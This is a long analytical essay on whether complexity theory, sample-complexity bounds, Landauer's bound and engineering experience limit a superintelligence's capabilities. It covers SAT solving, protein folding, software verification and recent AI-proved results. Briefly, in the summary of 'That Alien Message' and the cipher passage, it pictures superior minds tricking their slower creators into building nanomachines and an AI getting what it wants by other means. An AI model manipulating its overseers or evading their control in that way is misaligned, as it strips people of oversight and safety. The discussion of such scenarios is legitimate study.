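In another LessWrong discussion, a commenter summarised Gwern's essay and concluded that a problem's complexity class is almost no evidence about what an AI could do. Another commenter agreed that complexity is no barrier to general intelligence but rejected the wider claim, arguing that learning that sorting takes about n log n steps is strong evidence that it's easy, and learning that simulating quantum mechanics is outside P would be strong evidence that it's hard. This commenter acknowledged many exceptions but still called complexity "a decent heuristic", especially if it measures the average difficulty of finding an approximate answer. The first commenter then withdrew the strong version of the claim.

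Aaronson's survey supports the reply. Most problems in P that computer scientists care about turn out to be solvable in linear, quadratic or cubic time, while most of those outside P take exponential time with every known method. Randomisation and approximation also help less than they might seem to. Most theorists think that randomised algorithms can't solve anything in polynomial time that ordinary algorithms can't. For many NP problems, even getting reasonably close to the best answer is NP-hard. In 3-SAT, for example, a random assignment satisfies seven-eighths of the clauses on average if each clause contains three different variables. Johan Håstad proved that guaranteeing any fixed improvement on that fraction is NP-hard, even when some assignment satisfies every clause.

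This is a good answer to the claim that complexity theory has no practical use. The argument for a low ceiling still fails, because a task that is hard for an AI is hard for people too. Complexity theory can help identify tasks on which a superintelligence would fall well short of perfection, but it can't show how much better than people the superintelligence would do.

Aaronson also suspects that our experience is biased, because we don't attempt searches that we know are hopeless. His example in 2017 was a brute-force search for a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis up to a billion lines long. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge released such a proof, about 17 million lines long, which he found with Anthropic's AI, Claude (Rubinstein, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). It is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and the Lean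 and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day. Brute force is still hopeless, but Alpöge and Claude found a proof without it, as someone who trusts in better heuristics would have hoped. One success doesn't mean that other searches of that size are feasible.

Cryptography is the hardest case for the view that the theorems seldom bind, because cryptographers try to make typical instances of a problem as hard as the worst ones. Even *10 quick takes about AGI* says a superintelligence probably couldn't break some ciphers, though this probably wouldn't matter much to an AI with other ways of getting what it wants. Gwern cites intelligence agencies, which often don't need to break the mathematics. They have intercepted computers in the post to install bugs, tapped fibre-optic cables and obtained keys by legal order or theft.

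## The case that data, energy and time are the binding limits

Both sides so far have argued about how well a superintelligence could reason. A third group thinks reasoning is seldom what slows people down. Whether a drug works depends on facts about the body that nobody has observed yet, and the cells used to test it take days to grow however clever the experimenter is.

### What runs short when intelligence is plentiful

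In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, borrows an idea from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and once it has run out of planes, more pilots hardly help. Amodei thinks we should ask the same about intelligence: how much does being smarter help with a task, and what runs short when there is plenty of it? He lists five factors. Some of them have a theorem or a physical law behind them, and others don't:

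| Limiting factor | Amodei's example | Theorem or law behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Experiments on cells and animals take a fixed time | No general one |
| Need for data | Particle physicists have many theories but too little data to choose between them | Sample-complexity bounds |
| Intrinsic complexity | Three bodies orbiting one another | The mathematics of chaos |
| Constraints from humans | Legal requirements for clinical trials | None |
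| Physical laws | Erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy | Landauer's bound |

Amodei rejects both the idea that a superintelligence would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add almost nothing. He expects intelligence to find ways round most of the other factors over time, though not round physical laws. He guesses that biology will make 50–100 years of progress in 5–10 years. He is very sceptical about 100 years of progress in one year, because some experiments can't start until others have finished.

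An example shows what this forecast would require. Suppose a project takes ten years, and the researchers spend four of them waiting for experiments. An AI that did all the thinking instantly would still need four years, making it only 2.5 times as fast. To be ten times as fast, it would have to cut the waiting to a year or less by running experiments in parallel or needing fewer of them.

Amodei thinks this is possible because much of biology's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering cells. Many of these discoveries could have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. That delay clearly came from a lack of ideas. But Amodei chose his examples from successes, so they leave out projects that stalled for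 lack of data.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect slower change. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, both of which improve through practice and correction. AlphaZero mastered chess in a few hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars have taken more than two decades because their developers had to practise safely on real roads. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays wherever errors can do serious harm and nobody can simulate the task well. AI may need to experiment on people or economies to advance medicine and social science, and they think societies will not, and should not, let developers scale up such experiments quickly.

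Adoption takes time too. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until their owners rebuilt them around production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor also think some tasks have a high "irreducible error", which comes from randomness in the events. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections, because people's error is already close to that minimum.

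Their later restatement, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, extends the argument to AI that improves itself. It says that many of the limits on AI's power "are (and should be)" outside the AI system. The words in brackets matter, because they make the claim partly a recommendation. A government can repeal a rule about drug trials, and a reckless developer can ignore it, but neither can do that to a theorem. (Amodei's own follow-up essay is mainly about AI's dangers. Zvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, judged it entirely consistent with what Amodei had said before.)

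### How many observations a conclusion takes

Of the three limits, data has the clearest mathematics behind it. The sample complexity of a question is the number of observations needed to answer it with a given reliability. The standard example is telling a fair coin from one that lands heads with probability 1/2 + ε. Over n flips, the biased coin produces εn extra heads on average, but chance alone typically moves the count by about √n/2. The extra heads stand out only once n reaches the order of 1/ε². Equivalently, n flips can reveal a bias no smaller than about 1/√n, as Kazemi and Jog (2026) state in *Tight Information Complexity of the Coin Problem in the Broadcast Model*.

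This limit applies to every possible way of analysing the flips. For small ε, a method's probability of calling the biased coin biased can exceed its probability of calling the fair coin biased by at most about ε√n. If ε is 0.01, a superintelligence that sees 100 flips can be at most ten percentage points more likely to call the biased coin biased than to call the fair coin biased.

Clinical trials face the same problem. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give a formula for the number of patients in each arm of a trial that compares two cure rates, p₁ and p₂, whose average is p̄:

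n = [z₁√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

At the usual significance level, a trial of two equally good drugs has a 5% chance of wrongly finding a difference, and z₁ is 1.960. At 80% power, the trial has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size, and z₂ is 0.842. If the old drug cures 50% of patients, the formula gives these figures:

| Cure rate of the new drug | Patients per arm |
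|---|---|
| 51% | About 39,250 |
| 55% | About 1,565 |
| 60% | About 390 |
| 90% | About 20 |

The table supports both sides. No amount of intelligence will let a trial of 1,000 patients reliably detect an improvement of one percentage point. But if an AI designed a drug with a 90% cure rate, it would not take a large trial to show that the drug worked. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life. The mRNA vaccines for COVID worked very well, and regulators approved them in nine months.

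Safety testing is harder to speed up in this way. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 10,000, a trial needs about 30,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case, however high the drug's cure rate.

### The energy cost of erasing a bit

The physicist Rolf Landauer proposed in 1961 that erasing information must produce heat. A bit that could be 0 or 1 has two possible physical states, and erasing it leaves it in one known state, whichever it started in. This lowers its entropy by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow total entropy to fall, so the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least as much. At temperature T, they must therefore absorb at least kT ln 2 of heat. At room temperature, Landauer's bound is about 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit.

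Hardware is much closer to the bound when measured per transistor switch than per arithmetic operation. *Extra cost of erasure due to quantum lifetime broadening* (2024) puts the energy for switching one transistor at hundreds of times kT. According to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), Nvidia's H100 chip can do up to 1.4 × 10^12 operations on 16-bit numbers per joule. At that rate, each operation uses about 250 million times the minimum energy for erasing one bit. Since an operation erases many bits, the gap per bit is smaller.

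Engineers can't close the gap completely. *Quantum vs Classical Erasure* (Neuser, Xuereb and colleagues, 2026) points out that a device reaches the bound only with unlimited time, energy or complexity. In the experiments in *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells* (2025), ordinary computer memory missed the bound even with effectively unlimited time for erasure.

Computing could still become much more energy-efficient. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate that current CMOS chips could become about 200 times as efficient as they were in 2023. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* puts the total gain at about a millionfold for technology that approaches Landauer's bound. Reversible computers could go further, because the bound applies only to erasing bits, which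 they avoid. If efficiency kept doubling every two years, as Epoch AI found it had done historically, a 200-fold gain would take about 15 years and a millionfold gain about 40.

Landauer's bound matters most when the number of steps grows exponentially. A brute-force search for 3-SAT that runs exactly at the bound and erases only one bit per combination would need about 1,000 kilowatt-hours for 100 variables, which is affordable. For 200 variables, it would need the sun's entire output for nearly 400,000 years. Better hardware of the same kind could not avoid using that much energy, though a better algorithm could. For most other work, an AI would run short of chips and electricity long before it came near Landauer's bound.

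### How much an apple reveals

The main reply to the argument from data is that people waste most of the data they have. In protein structure prediction, for example, AI got far more out of existing data than people had. Eliezer Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) takes the idea much further.

In the story, humanity has an average IQ of 140, and the stars start to flicker in a pattern that carries one bit a second. The flickering stops after about 4.2 million bits and resumes ten years later. By then, scientists have worked out that the bits may form a picture of objects in five-dimensional space. The new bits form a second picture that confirms this, and the scientists begin to infer the physics of the senders' universe. They eventually trick the senders, who are slow and not very bright, into building nanomachines for them. Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence with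 a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple.

Yudkowsky accepts that, in theory, one more bit of data can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. This limit still allows a lot to be learned from little data, because 20 ideal bits are enough to pick out one hypothesis from a million equally likely ones. If the laws of physics are short enough to write on a few pages, 4.2 million bits are in principle far more than enough to identify them.

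A computational physicist who writes as titotal replies that most of the bits in a video have no bearing on the question. Newton's theory says that any two apples attract each other, but two 100-gram apples hanging half a metre apart would each move only about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds (titotal gives a smaller figure, apparently because of an arithmetic slip). A gentle breeze pushes them billions of times harder than their mutual attraction does. The webcam shows two apples falling side by side, not towards each other. To a mind that has never heard of the Earth, this is evidence against mutual attraction. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between two balls, but he needed a 160 kg ball, a specially built balance and a cage to keep out the wind.

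titotal illustrates the argument with a picture of an apple and one of some grass, then reveals that both are computer graphics. Neither program included any theory of gravity, so an AI that deduced general relativity from those pictures would have been wrong about the world that produced them.

Yudkowsky may have meant something weaker than titotal took him to mean. A mind only has to think of general relativity to have it under consideration, and history suggests that thinking of it can be the hard part. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions but world models might* reports an argument by the AI researcher Tom Zahavy that Einstein faced no crisis in the data, since observations had confirmed Newton's physics with extreme precision, and that he needed a new set of assumptions. Even so, astronomers had to photograph starlight near the sun during an eclipse to test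 the theory, so a superintelligence that had the idea centuries early might still have to wait for such photographs.

### What better reasoning can save

Prior knowledge reduces the number of observations needed, but by less than one might hope. If ε is 0.01 and the coin really is biased, each flip adds about 0.0002 on average to the natural logarithm of the odds that it is. A reasoner therefore needs about 15,000 flips to go from even odds to 20 to 1, and about 8,000 when starting from 4 to 1. Those starting odds have to come from earlier observations, and if they favor the wrong hypothesis, the reasoner needs more flips than one who starts at even odds.

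A better choice of experiment can save far more. It takes about 27,000 flips to tell a coin that lands heads 51% of the time from a fair one, with a 5% chance of each kind of error. If one coin never lands heads and the other does 1% of the time, about 300 flips are enough for the same reliability. The difference in the chance of heads, ε, is one percentage point in both cases, but *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2024) shows that the second takes on the order of 1/ε flips instead of 1/ε². A scientist who finds a measurement that should never come out positive unless the theory is true can therefore manage with about a hundredth of the data.

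Simulation helps when scientists know the rules of a system but have not worked out their consequences, but it can't supply a rule that nobody has observed or guessed. More generally, by a theorem called the data-processing inequality, processing data never increases the information they contain about a question. The theorem doesn't prevent an AI from finding something in old data that everyone else missed, because that information was already there.

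All these methods work by changing the question, the experiment or the starting odds. Once those are fixed, the same sample-complexity bound applies to a superintelligence and a student.

### Experiment or analysis

Recent evidence about which of the two now holds science back is indirect. Some of AI's most striking results in 2026 were in mathematics, including Alpöge and Claude's computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Amodei, Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this, since a mathematician needs no new observations and a computer can check a formal proof. But quick, reliable checking also makes mathematics unusually good for training AI, so AI's success there doesn't prove that experiments are what slow the other sciences down.

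A well-chosen experiment can save a lot of data, so it would help to know how well AI chooses experiments. ARIA (2026), a British research funding agency, describes a test in which models must discover hidden rules by designing experiments with fictitious instruments. The rules are invented, so a model can't recall them from its training.

*The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes assessing whether an AI can independently rediscover known scientific breakthroughs. A version of this test could show whether a discovery was delayed by missing data or by slow reasoning. Researchers would train an AI only on records from before the discovery. If it made the discovery, the data had been sufficient and people had been slow to see what they meant. If it failed, but succeeded once given the results of the next experiment, the missing data had been the obstacle. Repeating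 this for many discoveries would show how often each caused the delay.

A field experiment would test the claim about speed more directly. Funders could give some laboratories ten times as much AI and others more equipment and technicians, then compare how long each group took to reach reproducible results. If the extra AI hardly shortened the work, Narayanan and Kapoor's view would look right for that field. If the AI-rich laboratories finished several times faster because they needed fewer experiments, that would favour Amodei's view.

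## Do worst-case results describe real engineering problems?

Engineers have worked for decades on NP-hard and undecidable problems, so their record is a fair test of the first two views. If Naam is right, progress on such problems should stall at small sizes, for people and AI alike. If Gwern is right, progress should continue as long as nobody requires a guarantee for every input.

### How a SAT solver works

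A SAT solver searches for values that make a logical formula true. Chip designers use one to check that a redesigned circuit does the same thing as the original. They write a formula whose solutions are the inputs on which the two versions disagree, so if the solver proves that there are no solutions, the versions are equivalent. Gwern notes that planning problems can turn into formulas with millions of variables and clauses, and that solvers still handle them.

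Brute force is already hopeless at 100 variables, so most modern solvers use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), which João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah developed in the 1990s. Four clauses are enough to show how it works:

- not A, or not C, or D
- not A, or not C, or E
- not D, or not E
- B, or C, or F

The solver proceeds as follows:

1. **Guess.** It guesses that A is true, and then that B is true. Neither guess forces anything else.
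2. **Propagate.** It guesses that C is true. The first clause now forces D to be true and the second forces E to be true, but the third clause forbids having both.
3. **Learn.** It traces the conflict back. D and E followed from A and C, and B played no part. The solver therefore adds a new clause: not A, or not C.
4. **Backjump.** It undoes the guesses about C and B and returns to A, where the new clause forces C to be false. It guesses again that B is true, sets D to false, and has a solution.

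In a real formula, the solver might have made 20 guesses between A and C. A program that only backtracked could reach the same contradiction about a million times, once for each way of setting those 20 variables. The learned clause rules out all of those cases at once.

Learning helps most when conflicts have short explanations, as they often do in formulas from engineering. A circuit with 100 inputs and a million gates gives a formula with about a million variables, but once the solver has set the inputs, propagation fixes all the others. Each gate connects to only a few others, so a contradiction in one part of the chip seldom involves many variables from the rest. These features don't fully explain why CDCL works so well, and theorists still have no measure that reliably predicts which formulas will be easy.

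The organisers of the SAT Competition (2026) report that solvers now routinely handle many problems that seemed out of reach a decade ago. SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), from a research group in Karlsruhe that enters the competition, gives this year's winning results:

| Track | Cores | Seconds per formula | Core-seconds per formula | Formulas solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 276 |
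| Parallel | 32 | 1,000 | 32,000 | 300 |
| Cloud | 800 | 200 | 160,000 | 301 |

Recent competitions have set about 400 formulas, many of them deliberately hard, so the winners probably left a quarter or more unsolved.

The table gives Naam some support. Between the first row and the last, the computing allowance rises 32-fold, but the solvers solve only 9% more formulas. The comparison is rough because the solvers differ and splitting a search among many cores wastes some effort. A better method seems to have helped nearly as much with no extra computing. On the 32-core track, the winner used a new tool for exploiting symmetry and solved 300 formulas, while the runner-up solved 282.

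### Formulas that defeat solvers

Some quite small formulas are still too hard for plain CDCL. The best-known family encodes the false claim that n + 1 pigeons can fit into n holes without sharing. For each pigeon, one clause requires it to have a hole, and further clauses forbid any two pigeons from having the same one. The formula for 20 holes has only 420 variables. It is easy to see that the pigeons won't fit, but plain solvers struggle with fewer than 20 pigeons.

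Proof complexity, the study of how long proofs have to be, explains why. Every clause that CDCL learns follows from earlier clauses by resolution, a rule that infers "X or Y" from "X or P" and "Y or not P". When a CDCL solver reports that a formula has no solution, its learned clauses amount to a resolution proof, so it needs at least enough time to build the shortest such proof. In 1985 Armin Haken proved that every resolution proof of the pigeonhole principle is exponentially long in n.

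Haken's theorem needs no unproved assumption, so it would hold even if P = NP, but it applies only to proofs by resolution. The pigeonhole contradiction takes only a few lines to prove with inequalities instead of clauses, using 1 for true and 0 for false. Each of the n + 1 pigeons needs at least one hole, so the variables add up to at least n + 1. Each of the n holes takes at most one pigeon, so the same variables add up to at most n, which is a contradiction. A solver can also exploit symmetry. Because the pigeons are interchangeable, it can add clauses that fix their order and avoid repeating the same argument for every rearrangement.

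Random formulas are harder to handle than pigeonhole formulas. With about 4.27 three-variable clauses per variable, a random formula is roughly as likely to have a solution as not. When there is no solution, solvers have great trouble proving it, even for formulas with only several hundred variables. Resolution proofs are exponentially long for both kinds of formula. Counting gives short proofs for pigeonhole formulas, but nobody knows a method that does the same for random ones.

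Engineers seldom meet formulas with no structure, but some of the formulas they do meet are hard. For example, ordinary SAT solvers fail to prove that two multiplication circuits are equivalent at modest word lengths, so engineers use algebraic methods instead. Better theory may not help much. Fortnow (2026), in *Another Step Towards Optiland*, predicts that no version of the algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis will ever beat CDCL in practice.

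### How close the best routes are to perfect

Progress on the travelling salesman problem is recorded more exactly, because researchers can measure how far their answers are from perfect. The largest instance that Gwern lists as solved exactly has 85,900 cities. The "cities" were points on a computer chip that a laser had to visit, and there are about 10^386,500 possible tours of them. Finding the shortest tour and proving it was the shortest took about 136 years of processor time, spread over many machines. Gwern also cites a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that is within 0.0474% of the optimum, and dates it to 2007.

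Nobody knows the shortest tour of the world, so that percentage is calculated from a lower bound on its length. Researchers relax the rules, for example by letting the salesman make half a journey between two cities. The relaxed problem is easy to solve, and its solution can't be longer than the shortest real tour. They then add back rules that every real tour obeys, which raises the bound towards the length of the best tour they have found. If the bound reaches that length, the tour is optimal.

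More recent work has used realistic travel times. In 2025 William Cook and colleagues found a walking route around 81,998 bars in South Korea and proved that no route is shorter.

The lower bounds on tour length apply to a superintelligence too, so it could shorten the best known world tour by at most 0.0474%. Little room for improvement remains because people have already found a nearly optimal tour, even though the traveling salesman problem is NP-hard.

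Ordinary delivery planning involves several vans, limited loads and promised arrival times, and exact methods can fail with only a few hundred customers. The bounds are often looser too, so it is harder to know how much a better planner could save.

### Why proteins turned out to be predictable

One of Naam's examples was protein folding, in which a chain of amino acids folds into a particular shape. Gwern quotes Naam's claim that "some important scenarios of protein folding are exponentially difficult".

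In the simplest model of protein folding, each link in the chain either avoids water or doesn't, and the chain must lie along the lines of a grid without crossing itself. The best fold puts as many water-avoiding links as possible next to each other. In 1998, two groups of researchers proved that finding this fold is NP-hard, one for a flat grid and the other for a three-dimensional one.

In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of real proteins in a blind test, typically placing the backbone of the chain to within about the width of an atom. It did this without solving the NP-hard problem, because the theorems cover every possible sequence and evolved proteins are a very unusual selection of them. Cells have no special way of solving NP-hard problems either, so a chain that needed an exponentially long search to find its best shape would not fold in time to be useful. Natural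 selection would tend to remove such chains, leaving mostly proteins that fold quickly and reliably.

AlphaFold also avoided searching for the lowest-energy shape by learning from well over 100,000 experimentally determined structures and comparing each protein with its relatives in other species. If two distant positions in the chain tend to mutate together, they probably touch in the folded protein.

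AlphaFold 2 left part of the protein-folding problem unsolved. It predicts a protein's final shape but not how the chain folds into it. It is less accurate for proteins with few known relatives and for proteins that switch between shapes. Roughly a third of the material in human proteins has no fixed shape, so a single structure cannot describe it. None of these gaps follows from the NP-hardness theorems, which concern finding one best shape.

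Someone who designs a new protein has an even easier task in one respect, because they can choose a sequence that folds well. Similarly, an engineer who can't analyse one bridge or circuit can often build a different one that is easier to analyse. Worst-case theorems assume that the problem is given, but engineers often have some choice over which problem they solve.

### Rice's theorem and software verification

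Program verification looks like a better case for the first view, since Rice's theorem is unconditional. The theorem concerns properties of what a program does rather than how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether the program has it.

The proof uses the halting theorem. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program ever deletes a file. To find out whether some program P halts on a given input, we could write a new program that simulates P on that input, without letting it touch any real files, and then deletes a file. The new program deletes a file if and only if P halts, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

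(Strictly, this applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory. A machine with a fixed memory has finitely many states, so a checker could in principle follow it until it stops or repeats a state. But one kilobyte has 2^8192 possible states, so this is no help in practice.)

Verifying one particular program is a different task, because the engineer usually knows why the program should work, can write that reasoning down as a formal proof, and can rewrite any part that is hard to prove correct. For a long time, the obstacle was the amount of work. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying the 8,700 lines of code in seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) gives a figure of about three person-years for CompCert, a verified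 compiler.

*Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) argues that AI will make verification far cheaper. Language models sometimes produce invalid proofs, but these do no harm because a small checking program rejects them and the model can try again.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). They show, for example, that test programs built from a library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

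Claude's proofs also cover an easier setting than the one most people use. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) points out that the proofs are about programs for RISC-V chips that use a small standard library called musl, while most people run these libraries on other chips with a more complicated one, glibc. For example, the musl routine for comparing two pieces of text has 14 instructions and four branches on RISC-V. The glibc version that Leip's team had to verify does the same job but is much harder to reason about, with 316 instructions and 45 jumps.

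Leip's team, at the security firm Zellic and its partner V12, started in mid-September 2026 and at the end of October published a proof about a complete program running on an ordinary x86 processor. The proof assumes a specific model of processor and no interference from outside the program. It also allows for a crash during startup, before the main part of the program begins.

*Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) is mainly about such conditions. A computer can check a proof, but people still have to trust the model of the machine, the checker and the definition of what they wanted to prove. Keles would like people to name the verified properties instead of calling software "formally verified". He also thinks that some software, such as user interfaces, has no uniform notion of correctness to prove. More intelligence might help people notice a bad definition, but no proof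 can establish that a definition captures what they meant.

Rice's theorem still rules out a perfect scanner that works on every program, including one that an attacker wrote to be confusing. An organisation can do without such a scanner by refusing to run any program that arrives without a proof of safety. It would then reject some safe programs, but the theorem allows that kind of error.

### When even a good approximation is hard

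A designer who can't have a perfect chip layout may accept one that is "pretty good", to quote the Simons Foundation's *Approximately Hard*. But for some problems, guaranteeing even a pretty good answer is NP-hard, as Håstad showed for 3-SAT.

Suppose a museum wants a guard at one or both ends of every corridor and wants to employ as few guards as possible. This is the vertex cover problem. A simple method is to pick any corridor with no guard at either end, put guards at both ends, and repeat until every corridor has a guard. No two corridors picked this way share an end, so any plan needs at least one separate guard for each of them. The simple method uses two for each, so it uses at most twice the minimum.

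An unreleased OpenAI model proved in 2026 that this guarantee is essentially the best possible, because guaranteeing any fixed factor below two, such as 1.99, is NP-hard. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists the result. If P ≠ NP, a superintelligence has no fast method that guarantees a factor of 1.99 for every museum.

Another result on the same list concerns Max-Cut, the problem of splitting a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. In the 1990s Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a method that gives each point in the network an arrow and turns the arrows so that linked points face away from each other as far as possible. It scores a link whose arrows are at an angle θ as (1 − cos θ)/2. The best total score is at least the size of the largest cut, because any real cut corresponds to arrows that all point in one of two opposite directions.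 The method then slices the arrows into two groups with a random plane, which separates a linked pair with probability θ/π. The worst ratio between that probability and the score is

α = min over θ of (2/π) · θ/(1 − cos θ) ≈ 0.878

so on average the method finds a cut at least 87.8% as large as the best one. OpenAI's model proved that guaranteeing any fixed fraction above α is NP-hard.

The Unique Games theorem, which the same model proved, is more general. In a unique game, each variable takes one of k values, and each constraint links two variables so that the value of one determines the value of the other, as in "x is three more than y, counting round a clock with k hours". If all the constraints can hold together, it is easy to find a solution by trying each value for one variable and following the constraints to the others. If a few constraints must fail, this method no longer works,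 because nobody knows in advance which ones to ignore.

Subhash Khot conjectured in 2002 that unique games are extremely hard when nearly all, but not all, of the constraints can hold together. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) gives the exact form of the theorem. For any ε and δ between 0 and 1/2, there is a fixed k and a polynomial-time translation from 3-SAT into unique games whose variables take k values. If the 3-SAT formula has a solution, at least a fraction 1 − ε of the constraints can hold together, and if it has none, at most a fraction δ can. With ε and δ both set to 0.01, a fast method that always satisfied more than 1% of the constraints whenever 99% could hold would also solve 3-SAT, and P would equal NP.

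Aaronson (2026) says in *The Mathocalypse* that the theorem implies that for a wide range of optimisation problems, it is NP-hard to guarantee even slightly better results than a standard method of the kind Goemans and Williamson used. When OpenAI released the proof, a computer could check it, but apparently no human had understood it. In practice, the result still depends on the assumption that P ≠ NP, and Fortnow (2026) says in *Open No More* that nothing in the same release brought P versus NP closer to an answer.

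These theorems are also about the worst case, and restricting the inputs can weaken them considerably. If at most three corridors meet at any junction, the hardness result quoted in *Demaine-Gasarch-Hajiaghayi have written a book* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) rules out only a guarantee of getting closer than about 0.7% to the minimum (a ratio of 145/144). A paper cited in *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness* (2026) proved that unique games themselves are easy when the constraints form a very well-connected network.

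An engineer can also check how close a particular answer is to the best possible one. If the total score of the arrows is 1,000 and the method finds a cut of 990 links, that cut is within 1% of the best for that network, however the method performs on other networks.

### When an engineer should worry

For most design and planning, then, the evidence favours Gwern. A factory manager whose demand estimates are off by 5% gains little from a schedule guaranteed to be within 1% of the best. Hardness matters more when someone needs a guarantee that covers inputs nobody has seen yet, for example that a controller will always find a safe schedule within a millisecond. It also matters when an opponent picks the inputs, or when a near miss is worthless, as it may be for a circuit that gives the right answer only 99% of the time.

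Fortnow asks what anyone could do with P = NP, apart from breaking codes, that they can't already do by other means. One candidate is finding the smallest circuit that does a given job. Exhaustive search can find it only for circuits with a handful of inputs, and for circuits with more inputs, theorists can prove only very weak lower bounds on size. Nobody knows whether today's chips are 1% or 50% larger than they need to be. If the figure is large and the smaller designs are hard to find, computational hardness is already costing the industry a lot of money that nobody can see.

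To test whether hardness limits engineering in practice, researchers could let AI systems spend several years inventing new methods for ordinary industrial problems that nobody chose for their difficulty. The problems should have a wide gap between the best known answer and the best proven bound, and closing it should be valuable. Failure by today's solvers would not be enough, since they also fail on pigeonhole problems, which other methods solve easily. If the time needed kept growing exponentially with the size of the problem, whatever the method, Naam's view would look much stronger for those tasks. A proof like Haken's that covered all the methods tried would strengthen it further by ruling out that the AI had overlooked a shortcut.

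## What happens when a hardness assumption falls?

Most hardness results are conditional. Håstad's theorem on approximating 3-SAT, for example, constrains a superintelligence only if P ≠ NP, which nobody has proved. In October 2026, AI systems refuted another standard assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), so one supposed limit has already disappeared.

### What theorists have proved and what they assume

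Theorists can prove, without any hardness assumption, that some solvable problems take a long time. The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965, shows that computers can solve more problems when they have more time. For example, there is a problem that one program solves in about n³ steps and no program solves in about n².

The proof adapts the halting argument. A program D takes as input the text of any program P, which is n characters long. D runs P on that same text for up to n^2.5 of P's steps and then gives the opposite answer to P's, or answers "no" if P hasn't finished. Running another program adds little overhead, so D finishes within about n³ steps. Now suppose that some P always gives the same answers as D but needs only about n² steps. When D receives P's text, it has time to reach P's answer and give the opposite one, which is a contradiction.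 (If P is too slow on short inputs, we can add useless lines to its text until n^2.5 steps are enough.)

The same argument shows that some problems need exponential time, whether or not P equals NP. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that one of these problems is working out who wins, with perfect play, from a given chess position on an n-by-n board.

Nobody has managed to turn this argument into a proof that 3-SAT or timetabling is hard. In Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow wrote that the field lacked the tools to prove strong unconditional lower bounds, so it had to rely on assumptions. The main statements now stand as follows:

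| Statement | Meaning | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time hierarchy theorem | More time solves more problems | Proved |
| P ≠ NP | Some problems with easily checked solutions have no polynomial-time method | Open |
| One-way functions exist | Some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse on typical inputs | Open |
| ETH | 3-SAT needs exponential time | Refuted |
| Strong ETH | With long enough clauses, no method does much better than brute force | Refuted |
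| VP ≠ VNP | Additions and multiplications alone can't compute permanents in polynomial time | Proved |

ETH implies P ≠ NP, but P ≠ NP doesn't imply ETH. The refutation therefore leaves P versus NP open.

In 2016 Fortnow thought nobody could be completely confident in strong ETH or Khot's Unique Games Conjecture, but he didn't expect computer scientists to disprove either soon. Ten years later AI had refuted strong ETH and proved the Unique Games Conjecture. The refutation removed the support for one of Fortnow's examples, the claim, implied by strong ETH, that finding the edit distance between two texts (the fewest single-letter changes that turn one into the other) takes about n² steps.

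### What the Exponential Time Hypothesis said

Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed ETH in 1999. It says that there is some constant c > 0 such that every method for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps on the worst formulas with n variables. The constant could be small, so ETH allowed a lot of progress:

| Method | Growth | Steps for 100 variables | Steps for 1,000 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
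| Brute force | 2^n | 10^30 | 10^301 |
| Monien and Speckenmeyer, 1985 | 1.618^n | 8 × 10^20 | 10^209 |
| Schöning, 1999 | 1.334^n | 3 × 10^12 | 10^125 |
| PPSZ, with the 2026 analysis | 1.307^n | 4 × 10^11 | 10^116 |

These figures leave out constants and other slower-growing factors. At a billion steps a second, 4 × 10^11 steps take about seven minutes, but with 1,000 variables even the best of these guarantees is useless.

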